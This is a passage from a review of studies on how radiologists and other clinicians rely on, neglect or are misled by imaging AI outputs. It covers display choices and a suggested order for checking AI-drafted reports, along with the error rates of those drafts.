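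Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, also found that physicians often followed wrong outputs but were more accurate overall with the tool. Thirteen American physicians read 750 still images with and without a tool that looks for eight signs of abnormal development. They found 88.5% of the abnormalities with the tool and 54.2% without it, and specificity rose from 80.7% to 87.9%. The tool was wrong about 12% of the time, and the physicians followed it in 70% of its misses and 76% of its false alarms. Taken alone, those rates could suggest severe over-reliance. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool. Some of the physicians did not read fetal ultrasound regularly, so the group had more to gain from the tool than specialists would have.

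### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They saw some X-rays alone, some with clinical history, some with an algorithm's predictions and some with both. For each abnormality, the algorithm gave a probability, and the radiologists gave their own by moving a slider.

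The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists. The radiologists' answers moved towards the algorithm's, reducing the average gap by 18%, but became no more accurate on average. The clinical history did make their answers more accurate.

To see what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. Their model uses odds, so that a probability of 60% becomes odds of 1.5 to 1:

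log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is in a patient with the abnormality than in one without it. An ideal reader would give both the AI's evidence and their own reading a weight of 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect", and reserve "automation bias" for people who weight the AI more heavily than their own reading.

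Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 60% likely, and the AI's output is ten times more likely in a patient without it. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, an ideal reader would lower the probability to 13%. With the estimated weights, it falls only to 44%. The radiologist has given the AI too little weight if it is right, but even if it is wrong, its output has changed their view of the abnormality from likely to unlikely. A clinician can therefore undervalue an AI tool overall and still be misled by its errors.

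The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as an independent opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray. A faint shadow may raise both the radiologist's and the AI's estimates of the probability of pneumonia, and a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as new evidence counts the shadow twice. This did the most harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain, with a probability between 20% and 60%. In those cases the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, but an ideal reader would have lowered them. The AI did help when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent.

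Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two broad categories of chest abnormality and one academic algorithm, but the study does undermine the usual assumption that a person with AI must do at least as well as either alone.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, also found that the radiologists they studied were wary of AI. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reader, either an AI tool or another radiologist, had marked them. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the reviewer would reach the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was AI. Telling the reviewers who had made the marks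 raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%. Their caution mainly helped them reject the AI's false alarms, but there were too many for this to compensate. Final accuracy was 80.8% when AI read first, against 85.0% when a radiologist did.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether labeling advice as AI-generated matters. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers attributed some of it to AI. Wrong advice made physicians less accurate whether it was attributed to AI or to a person.

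Radiologists can also correctly overrule AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* examined X-rays of children with brittle bones. On 86 occasions, at least five of the seven radiologists contradicted the tool, and they were right 76 times. In 52 of those 76, the tool had missed a fracture, so radiologists do not always assume a bone is intact when the AI flags nothing. The count excludes occasions when most of the radiologists accepted a wrong result.

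### What in the designs explains the difference

| Experiment | Form of the output | Source of the output | Cases with a wrong output | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | One suggested category | Simulated | 12 of 50 | Cases with a correct suggestion |
| Taib and colleagues | Marks with scores | Commercial tool | 28 of 60 | The same cases read alone |
| Kim and colleagues | Marks on arteries | Commercial tool | 10 of 20 | The same cases read alone |
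| Agarwal and colleagues | A probability for each abnormality | Academic algorithm | Not selected for errors | Readings without AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The first three experiments report what happened when the output was wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' main result is an average over right and wrong outputs, so it doesn't distinguish radiologists who ignore good advice from those who follow poor advice.

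The way readers record their answers also affects how often they count as following a wrong output. On a slider, a small shift towards a wrong AI output is a small error. When a radiologist must choose a category or decide whether to recall a woman, the same shift can change the answer, which then counts as completely wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm also gave a number for every abnormality it covered, whereas Lunit's tool put no mark on a cancer it missed, so readers had no figure to question.

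The radiologists' preparation also differed. Agarwal and colleagues gave theirs accuracy figures and 50 examples of the algorithm's output, then tested whether they had understood the instructions. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Money does not seem to explain the difference, because Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, with no significant effect. No experiment changed the other features one at a time, so how much each contributes is still a guess.

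### Why people follow a wrong output

One proposed explanation is that AI marks make readers stop searching sooner, which psychologists call early quitting. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* connects this with marks on medical images, especially those on screen from the start (see the next section). Taib and colleagues' eye tracking partly supports the idea. For cancers that the AI missed, readers fixated on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a 6% drop, but the share of these cancers that they found fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked directly at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, but the number of fixations per second does not show whether they looked at it.

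A narrower search is not always harmful, because looking mainly where the AI points is efficient when it points to the right place. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a 2025 eye-tracking study from Nijmegen in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the marked areas and less on the rest of the breast. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) gives their sensitivity as 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, a difference that was not significant.

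Another explanation is that some AI errors take more work to check than others. A reader can dismiss a harmless mark in a moment, but has to search both breasts to find a cancer the AI missed. This fits Taib and colleagues' results, in which readers coped with false alarms but not with misses. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) extends the argument to full diagnoses, which take about as much work to check as to make, but notes that nobody has tested it directly.

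The closest thing to a test is a randomised experiment from outside medicine, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. But the extra effort was in correcting errors, so people may have noticed some errors and left them because changing them was a nuisance. In medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that trained pathology experts relied more on AI under time pressure, as one would expect if people give up checking first.

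Earlier correct answers could plausibly build trust that leads clinicians to follow a wrong one, but the researchers assumed this more than they tested it. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, and Kim and colleagues showed five correct detections to build trust. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study saw many more examples and still gave the AI too little weight, so familiarity alone does not lead to over-reliance.

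The rarity of errors is the least tested explanation. People who use a tool that is nearly always right get little practice at spotting its errors. None of these experiments gave similar readers the same task with different AI error rates, which would be necessary to test this. The AI was wrong in 2.3% of the lung diagnoses and about 12% of the fetal images. Clinicians agreed with its errors at similar rates in both, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to mean much.

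### How a biased reader can still do better with AI

In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers lost 32 percentage points of sensitivity on the cancers that the AI tool missed. If a tool finds 900 of the cancers in 1,000 women with breast cancer, the same loss would mean that readers miss 32 more of the other 100 than they would have missed alone. To break even, they would have to find 32 more of the 900 that the tool marks, a gain of 3.6 points. If the tool finds only 700, readers would miss 96 more of the other 300 and would have to gain 13.7 points on the 700.

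In general, the gain needed is the loss multiplied by (1 − *s*)/*s*, where *s* is the tool's sensitivity.

| Cancers the tool finds | Cancers lost among those it misses | Gain needed on those it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 16 of 50 | 1.7 points |
| 90% | 32 of 100 | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 64 of 200 | 8.0 points |
| 70% | 96 of 300 | 13.7 points |
| 65% | 112 of 350 | 17.2 points |

The last row matches the mix of cancers in Taib and colleagues' test set, where the tool found 26 of 40. A gain of 17 points may not be possible. If readers alone already find 90% of the cancers that the tool marks, they can gain at most ten points, and a tool with 70% sensitivity cannot break even, however clear its marks are. With a tool of 90% sensitivity, readers would need to gain about a third of those ten points to break even.

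So the same readers, with the same 32-point weakness, could do worse with AI on a test set full of its errors but better in a screening programme. The MASAI trial shows that a programme using AI can do better overall. Sensitivity was higher in its AI group even after counting any cancers that radiologists missed because they trusted the software, though the trial does not rule out such misses. It also cannot separate the effect of the AI's marks from the effect of having only one radiologist read most of the mammograms. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that, in another prospective study, general radiologists using AI found cancers at about the same rate as breast specialists.

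The calculation counts every cancer equally and leaves out false alarms. It also offsets the cancers readers miss because of the AI against those they find because of it, even though these are in different women. A department that tracks only its total detection rate will not notice the women whose cancers its readers missed because of the AI.

### How far the figures carry over to a clinic

The 32-point figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten readers and 14 cancers, with one company's tool. Hall adds that the readers had little experience of using AI, so the result doesn't show how they would behave once they were used to it. Reliance may change over years of use, so it needs to be monitored.

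The effect of wrong outputs on readers may be no smaller in a clinic than in these tests, even though the test sets contained so many errors. If six women in 1,000 have cancer and the tool finds 90% of the cancers, a reader will see a cancer the tool missed about once in 1,700 mammograms. In Taib and colleagues' test, the rate was about one in four. The test set greatly exaggerates how often readers face such a case, but may not exaggerate how often they follow the tool when they do. Readers who notice that a tool is often wrong may trust it less than they would in a clinic. Two-thirds of the women in the test also had cancer, which may have made the readers more alert than usual.

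When researchers simulate a tool and choose its wrong answers themselves, as in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, those answers may be more or less believable than a real product's mistakes. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using errors that a commercial tool had made.

No mistake in these experiments could harm a patient. Real consequences might make radiologists check more carefully, but might also make them more likely to follow the AI if they expect to have to defend overruling it, as two of Kim and colleagues' readers did. Most of the experiments also used stored images at a workstation. In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for staff who perform ultrasound scans, Elnaeem (2026) found no experiment that had given these staff deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan, when they can still move the probe and look again.

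## Choosing when and how the output is shown

A hospital can do little about a commercial AI tool's errors, but it has some control over how the output is shown to clinicians. The tool's settings and its connection to the PACS and the reporting system determine whether clinicians see the output before or after forming an opinion, whether it includes an explanation, where it appears in the report and whether it is kept on file. Researchers have varied several of these factors while keeping the AI's answers the same. Most of the effects are modest, and some of the safeguards that sound most sensible have not been tested this way.

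### Before or after the clinician's own reading

A tool works as a concurrent reader if its output is on the screen while the radiologist interprets the image, and as a second reader if the output appears only afterwards. The main reason to show it during interpretation is to save time, while the main reason to wait is to avoid anchoring, which can also occur without AI. Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022), in *Biasing Influence of ‘Mental Shortcuts’ on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, showed that radiologists can overlook breast cancer when they have earlier diagnostic information about the patient.

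Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested when to show AI answers to 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight had to record their own answers before seeing the AI's, and could then revise them. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*, ran a randomised crossover trial in which 36 ultrasound doctors classified images and videos of fetal brains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 physicians working through written cases with a language model.

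| Experiment | Score, AI from the start | Score, AI second | Time per case, AI from the start | Time per case, AI second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 91% | 90% | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Lin and colleagues | 80% | 82% | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |
| Everett and colleagues | 85% | 82% | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

None of the differences in score is large. Lin and colleagues had decided in advance that a gap under three points would not count, and they recommended showing the output from the start because it was quicker. Both arrangements led to higher scores than working without AI, which gave 73% in Lin and colleagues' trial and 75% in Everett and colleagues'.

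The order had a clearer effect on agreement with the AI. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study reported it 71% of the time if they had seen the flag from the start and 65% if they had given their own answer first. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start did slightly better when it was right and slightly worse when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. For findings that needed urgent care, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists accepted a flag.

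Radiologists who answer before seeing the AI's output can anchor on their own answers. The eight who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they would often have done better to adopt its answer. They also rated it less useful than the other group did.

AI's effect on the time needed to read lung CT scans is uncertain. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of nodule detection and estimated that AI added 78 seconds per scan as a second reader and saved 11 seconds as a concurrent one. Neither estimate was significantly different from zero, and each came from three studies or fewer. But an extra 78 seconds on each of 40 scans would add 52 minutes to a day's work, so a department should time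 its own readers before making the second-reader arrangement compulsory. That arrangement might increase sensitivity by about two percentage points over concurrent reading, according to *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, a systematic review that found only two studies comparing them.

Radiologists in the MASAI breast screening trial used the slower order, reading each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*). A screening programme that adopts MASAI's rule of one reader for most women but displays the marks immediately is therefore using an arrangement the trial did not test.

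A first reading without AI is also easy to spoil. Hiding the AI's marks in the PACS achieves little if a worklist column already shows "haemorrhage". The Royal College of Radiologists requires the analysis to finish before a case reaches the worklist, but radiologists can still read the case without AI first if the software withholds the output until they have recorded an answer.

The clinician's answer can also anchor the AI. Everett and colleagues instructed their language model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. Such a second opinion may repeat the physician's mistake with better arguments. To avoid this, the software should generate its answer before it receives the clinician's.

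### Giving up a correct answer

A radiologist who answers first may still abandon a correct answer when the AI contradicts it. The Milan study mentioned in the previous section measured how often this happens. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues (2026) at the European Institute of Oncology asked six breast radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, to read 200 mammograms in three rounds at least a month apart. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they read alone in the first round and with an AI tool's suggested category, on a scale like BI-RADS, in the second. In the third, they also had a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that most influenced the algorithm.

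The researchers shifted 30% of the suggestions by one BI-RADS category without telling the radiologists. A shift that small is easy to believe, but it can make the difference between a follow-up scan and a biopsy. The radiologists saw the suggestion before making their own decision in some cases and after it in others.

| | Category only | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion seen first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
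| Gave up a correct first answer for a wrong suggestion | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two rows measure different things. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion first and agrees with it might have made the same mistake alone, whereas one who records the correct category and then changes it was right before seeing the AI's answer. The 33.9% may understate how often radiologists gave up a correct answer, because the 180 readings probably include some in which the first answer was already wrong.

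The radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues hardly ever changed their answers, so a first reading clearly protects some decisions better than others. The task may explain the difference. Whether a dog's X-ray shows a particular finding is a yes-or-no question, while neighbouring BI-RADS categories differ by degree, and conceding one category may feel more like refining an answer than reversing it.

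When radiologists saw a wrong suggestion first, the two least experienced followed it in 25 of 60 readings (41.7%), and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). Half the women in the test had cancer, and the AI made errors far more often than a product in use does, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it happens in screening.

### Heatmaps, rationales and confidence

Heatmaps roughly halved both kinds of error, a larger effect than any other display change in these experiments. There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in a clinic. First, the radiologists always had the heatmaps in the last round, when they were reading the same mammograms for the third time. Second, the researchers altered the suggested category but left the algorithm unchanged. If the heatmap still came from that algorithm, it could reveal the error by contradicting the category, for example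 by highlighting a suspicious area next to a reassuring suggestion. When a real product makes a mistake, the category and the heatmap come from the same faulty analysis and are more likely to agree.

The radiologists were still wrong in more than one in six of these readings with a heatmap on the screen. The researchers suggest that some may have misread the coloured patterns or gone back to using mental shortcuts.

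A written rationale is easier to understand than a heatmap, and this can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Jiyoung Song and colleagues (2026) at Seoul National University Hospital gave ten readers 100 chest imaging cases with a language model's suggested diagnosis and its reasons. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better rationales reduced the odds of rejecting a correct suggestion by 21%, but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71%. In one case, a woman had a solitary fibrous tumour, but the model suggested synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer. Its rationale, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality, described a well-defined nodule and how it took up contrast dye, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis. In another case, an excellent rationale for a rare fungal infection led all five readers to the right answer,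 after three had started with a wrong one.

Greater expertise cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 46%. Song and colleagues attribute this to experts' ability to tell persuasive but unsound reasoning from a clinically valid explanation. This makes sense, since the description of the nodule could be accurate and still not favour a sarcoma over a benign tumour. Only someone who knows how both look would notice the gap in the argument. This knowledge helps less when the output is only a category, because there is no argument to examine. That may be why Pesapane and colleagues' most experienced radiologists were not much better protected than the beginners. Song and colleagues add that expertise can anchor the reader.

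ChatGPT was right in 76% of cases in one half of the experiment and 27% in the other. AuntMinnie attributes the difference to the image descriptions that radiologists wrote for the more accurate half. But that half also used a newer model, ChatGPT-5 instead of ChatGPT-4o, so the descriptions may explain only part of the difference. A model that works from a radiologist's description also cannot detect what the radiologist left out.

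Confidence can appear as a number, a flag or both. Fogliato and colleagues displayed the AI's confidence in every finding and added a red triangle when it reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. The AI's confidence was almost the same in both groups, and radiologists could see the number, so the triangle probably caused most of the jump. Radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the output reported 25% and 40%. Whoever sets the threshold for a flag therefore partly decides what radiologists report.

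A lower threshold produces more marks, and each takes time to dismiss. AuntMinnie reports that readers in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. The heavily marked mammograms may also have been harder to read. In the pilot study *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, boxes on chest X-rays drew readers' attention to the abnormality sooner and held it there longer, but readers took more time overall.

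Marks can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, AI annotations on chest X-rays made internal medicine and emergency doctors significantly more accurate. Radiologists became more confident, but their slight gain in accuracy could have been due to chance, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. If a department pilots a new display by asking radiologists whether it helps, it may be measuring only their confidence.

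### A separate window, a side panel or a prefilled field

A tool can show its findings in a separate window, in a panel beside the report, or in the report's own fields. Clinicians must add findings from a window or panel to the report themselves, whereas prefilled findings stay in unless the clinician removes them. A clinician who is interrupted before checking a prefilled field can therefore leave a finding in the report that nobody has considered. Researchers do not seem to have compared the three options directly.

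The closest evidence comes from *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025). At the university hospital in Aachen, eight readers reported the same 35 bedside chest X-rays three times while a camera tracked their eyes. Four were novices, including two medical students, and four were trainee radiologists with more experience. They typed free text in the first session, chose values from lists in a structured template in the second, and edited a template prefilled by AI in the third. The study measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of six experts, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

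| | Free text | Structured template | AI-prefilled template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the experts | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Time per X-ray | 88 seconds | 37 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Novices' gaze resting on the X-ray | 28.4 seconds | 16.5 seconds | 8.8 seconds |
| Experienced readers' gaze resting on the X-ray | 8.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 6.5 seconds |

Most of the time saving came from the template, which saved 51 seconds. AI prefilling saved another 12, but for experienced readers the extra saving was under five seconds and not significant. A department that still reports in free text could get much of the time saving from a good template, with no AI output to check. Accuracy, however, improved only with the AI.

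The novices looked at the X-ray for about half as long when the AI had filled in the template, although the difference between the two templates was not statistically significant. They may have been searching more efficiently, or just glancing at the image to confirm what the fields already contained. Their agreement with the experts improved, which favours the first explanation on average, but average agreement does not show how often they left a wrong value in place.

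The AI alone scored 0.81, so the readers' edits made its reports worse overall. Khoobi and colleagues had introduced the tool as a "work in progress" that might make mistakes, and six of the eight readers said they had little trust in it. The warning was meant to prevent over-reliance, but it may have made the reports somewhat less accurate. The AI had an advantage because it was trained on X-rays from the same hospital, and all the readers were students or trainees, so specialists might have improved its reports. The sessions also ran in a fixed order, so any practice effect favored the prefilled template.

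The template affected where people looked. It had no fields for pneumothorax or bones, and readers paid less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs, with or without AI. Each field started at "none" or "normal", so a reader who skipped one reported a normal result even without AI. Starting each field at "not assessed" and blocking sign-off until the reader changes it would prevent this but require more clicks.

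### Whether the result stays on file

Radiologists may be more willing to disagree with an AI result if nobody will see that they disagreed. Bernstein and colleagues tested this on the chest X-rays described in the previous section, half of which showed lung cancer. Radiologists had to decide whether each patient needed a CT scan. In one session the researchers told them that the AI result would stay on file, and in another that it would be deleted. In the last session the result stayed on file and a box outlined any area the AI flagged as suspicious. The table gives the radiologists' errors on the 12 X-rays for which the invented AI result was wrong.

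| | Cancers missed (4 X-rays with a false "normal") | False alarms (8 X-rays with a false "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Deleting the result significantly reduced false alarms but not missed cancers, and the box significantly reduced only missed cancers. Both effects were small compared with the harm the wrong results did in every version. Bernstein and colleagues excluded one of the six radiologists, who had seen through the cover story, which left only 20 readings behind each figure for missed cancers and 40 behind each figure for false alarms. The difference between keeping and deleting the result was about two false alarms.

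The effect of the box is also puzzling, because the software drew one only when the result was "abnormal", so the four missed cancers had no box in any session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved radiologists effort, leaving them more able to question a "normal" result. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could explain the improvement equally well.

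Some hospitals already delete the AI's marks. Mark Watts, who wrote the image retention policy for a group of 19 hospitals, decided that radiologists should see the AI's boxes on mammograms while reading but that the archive should not keep them. Deleting the boxes may make it easier to overrule the tool, but it also destroys the evidence an auditor would need. Hospitals covered by the EU's AI Act will have to keep some logs anyway. As a compromise, hospitals could keep the output in a restricted log outside the patient's record. Nobody knows whether this would relieve the pressure to agree with the tool, since radiologists would still know a record of the disagreement existed.

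### Which safeguards have been tested

Requiring clinicians to read each case before seeing the AI output has the most evidence behind it. It makes them somewhat less likely to accept what the AI flags and adds between zero and about 80 seconds per case, but it has not produced a clear gain in overall accuracy. Pesapane and colleagues recommend it, together with a written record of the first impression, although their own radiologists gave up correct answers after reading first about as often as they followed wrong suggestions when they saw the AI output first. The record may be more valuable than the reading itself, because a colleague can use it to review cases in which a radiologist changed an answer to match the AI, and it could matter if a case reaches a jury. Singh and colleagues also argue that regular reading without AI preserves radiologists' skills and lets trainees acquire them.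 They suggest using the second-reader arrangement periodically for this purpose, which would take less time than using it for every scan. A clinician who resents the required first reading can still get around it by entering "normal" to reveal the output.

The evidence for hiding the output until the clinician asks for it comes mainly from outside medicine. Fogliato and colleagues summarise experiments in which people who had to request the AI's advice, or wait for it, relied on it less and made better decisions, but took longer. Most of these studies used lay participants. The arrangement is at least practicable in hospitals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) describes a system for detecting clots in the lung arteries in which radiologists see the AI's prediction by moving the pointer over a notification, and the software logs whether they do so and for how long. *The impact of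 AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a mammography pilot, put its heatmaps behind a button and also recorded each use. The main risk is that a busy radiologist never asks, and a cancer that the tool found goes unreported. For an urgent finding such as a brain bleed, that risk probably outweighs the benefit.

So far, marking unreviewed text is only a recommendation. The reporting system could show AI-written text in its own colour until the clinician confirms or edits it. That colour must have only one meaning, unlike the red in the University of Pennsylvania's template. The marking should clear only after a deliberate action, because passing the cursor over a sentence does not show that the clinician has reviewed it. Other doctors who can open the draft before sign-off also need to see the marking, so it must be kept when the draft is transferred to the hospital's records.

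The Mainz template lets radiologists confirm each finding separately, and IHE's newer profile provides a way to record their decisions, but neither is evidence that the clicks make anyone look more carefully. In the data-labelling experiment in the previous section, extra effort put people off correcting errors, so rejecting a finding should probably be as easy as accepting it. Many products instead make acceptance easier by offering one button to accept everything. However, a draft CT report may contain dozens of statements, most of them that an organ is normal, and a radiologist who has to confirm each one will soon click without reading. A department could require separate confirmation only for findings that would change treatment and statements that rule out an emergency. This would still not prompt radiologists to check for abnormalities that the AI has left out.

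## Checking a report that AI has drafted

A radiologist who dictates a report looks at the image first, but an AI draft is already written when the radiologist starts reading. The draft can miss a finding or invent one, and neither mistake is easy to see in the text.

When a draft misses a rib fracture, there is no wrong description to correct, and the draft may even say the bones look normal. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, give an example from Northwestern Medicine, a hospital group in Chicago. They used software to search the AI drafts of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, without showing clinicians the alerts. Radiologists had reported 33 of these and told the patients' doctors, and the software flagged 24 of the 33 (72.7%). In eight of the other nine cases, the radiologist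 had called the pneumothorax small, suspected or uncertain, but the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. That wording leaves out the radiologist's doubt, so someone checking the draft has no particular reason to look again.

An invented finding can sound plausible because of how the model writes. Page (2026), in *AI system curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports*, explains that as a report grows, the model relies more on its own text and less on the image. An enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs often occur together in heart failure, so a model that has reported an enlarged heart may add fluid even if the lungs are clear. Radiologists have seen that pair many times, so the invented finding is easy to accept. The University at Buffalo team whose work Page describes tries to prevent this by drafting the report one body region at a time. Their software also runs the model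 with the region hidden. If the model still predicts the same finding, that finding may have come from language patterns rather than the image.

Products differ widely in how often they invent findings. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from Harrison.ai, cites a comparison in which the rate ranged from 5.7% for the company's own earlier model to 53.8% for another model, MedRAX.

### An order for the check

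The safest order starts with the image, because a radiologist who reads the draft first may search only for what it mentions.

1. Read the request and look at any earlier scans. Then go through the whole image with the draft closed, noting each abnormality in a word or two.
2. Open the draft and look for each abnormality on the list. If one isn't there, the draft has probably missed it.
3. Take every abnormality that is in the draft but not on the list back to the image, and judge that region without relying on the sentences around it. Either the radiologist overlooked something or the software invented it.
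4. Check each sentence that rules out an emergency, such as a pneumothorax or a bleed, even if it seems obviously right.
5. Check sides, sizes and units, and compare any "unchanged" or "larger" with the earlier scan itself.
6. Read the impression last, against the corrected findings, because an edit to the findings may not have carried over.

Only the first two steps can reveal a missed finding. They are also the steps a hurried radiologist is most likely to skip, because a draft can be corrected and signed without them. The experiments in the previous section found modest effects from reading first, and none tested it with a full drafted report, so the case for this order rests more on logic than on measurement.

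### How often the draft itself is wrong

On 11 November 2026, Mosaic Clinical Technologies announced an internal study of 237,905 CT scans and X-rays that radiologists had already reported without AI. Models from Cognita, its AI unit, drafted new reports for the same images. Panels of board-certified radiologists, who did not know the source of each finding, then reviewed a random sample of the cases in which the draft, the original report or both contained one of 50 important conditions.

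For X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, 3.7% of the drafts had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the original reports. For chest X-rays, 91.2% of the drafts and 83.0% of the original reports had no errors. For CT, the company says only that the drafts' rate of significant errors was comparable or lower. Nobody had edited these drafts, so the figures measure the quality of what radiologists would start from, not of what the doctor who ordered the scan would receive.

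The models also found things the radiologists had not reported, adding about 40% more confirmed findings on average. On CT, the gain ranged from 5.2% to 109.6% depending on the condition, and was 40.6% for free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel. These figures count only additions, and the announcement has no matching figure for abnormalities that radiologists had reported but the drafts missed. Those are what a radiologist checking a draft most needs to know about. An abnormality missing from both reports might never have reached the panel.

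Other comparisons are less favourable to the drafts. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) summarises a study in which seven chest radiologists judged reports on X-rays from 1,539 people. They accepted 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports when minor revisions were allowed, but only 66.8% and 75.7% when they were not. The AI reports included 81.2% of the abnormalities that needed further attention, against 59.4% for the radiologists' reports, but they also described 19.0% of the other X-rays as abnormal, against 6.4%. Somebody checking these drafts would spend much of the time removing false alarms.

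The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* gives acceptance rates of 65.4% for drafts by the company's earlier model and 79.6% for radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) cites another chest X-ray study with a smaller gap, in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. They noted missed findings in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports, and invented findings in 11.3% and 9.7% respectively.

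Error rates vary partly because the models have improved quickly and partly because studies define errors differently. A reviewer may reject a report for a reason that would never affect treatment. So a hospital cannot apply the error rate from a study of one product to another product, or even to the same product on a different kind of scan.

### What reaches the signed report

In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of what happens when readers edit flawed drafts. One radiologist and two trainees each reported 20 chest CT scans, half from a draft and half from a template of normal findings. The drafts were imitations that GPT-4 wrote from the scans' real reports, adding one to three errors to half the drafts.

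The median time to a signed report fell from 573 seconds to 435 with AI drafts. An independent radiologist found eight clinically significant errors in 30 reports written with drafts and eleven in 29 written without. With so few reports, a difference this small could easily be due to chance, and the experiment could also have missed a real increase in errors. Acosta and colleagues did not report what share of the planted errors the readers caught.

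The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. This would have drawn the readers' attention to invented findings, but where the draft omitted a finding, it contained only an unhighlighted sentence reporting nothing abnormal. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI, the maker of a2z-Drafter.

The Northwestern study covered AI drafts in live use from November 2023 to April 2024. Each draft appeared within seconds of the X-ray, in a template that radiologists could choose in their usual reporting system. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays reported this way with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported just before they began using the tool. The study was not randomized.

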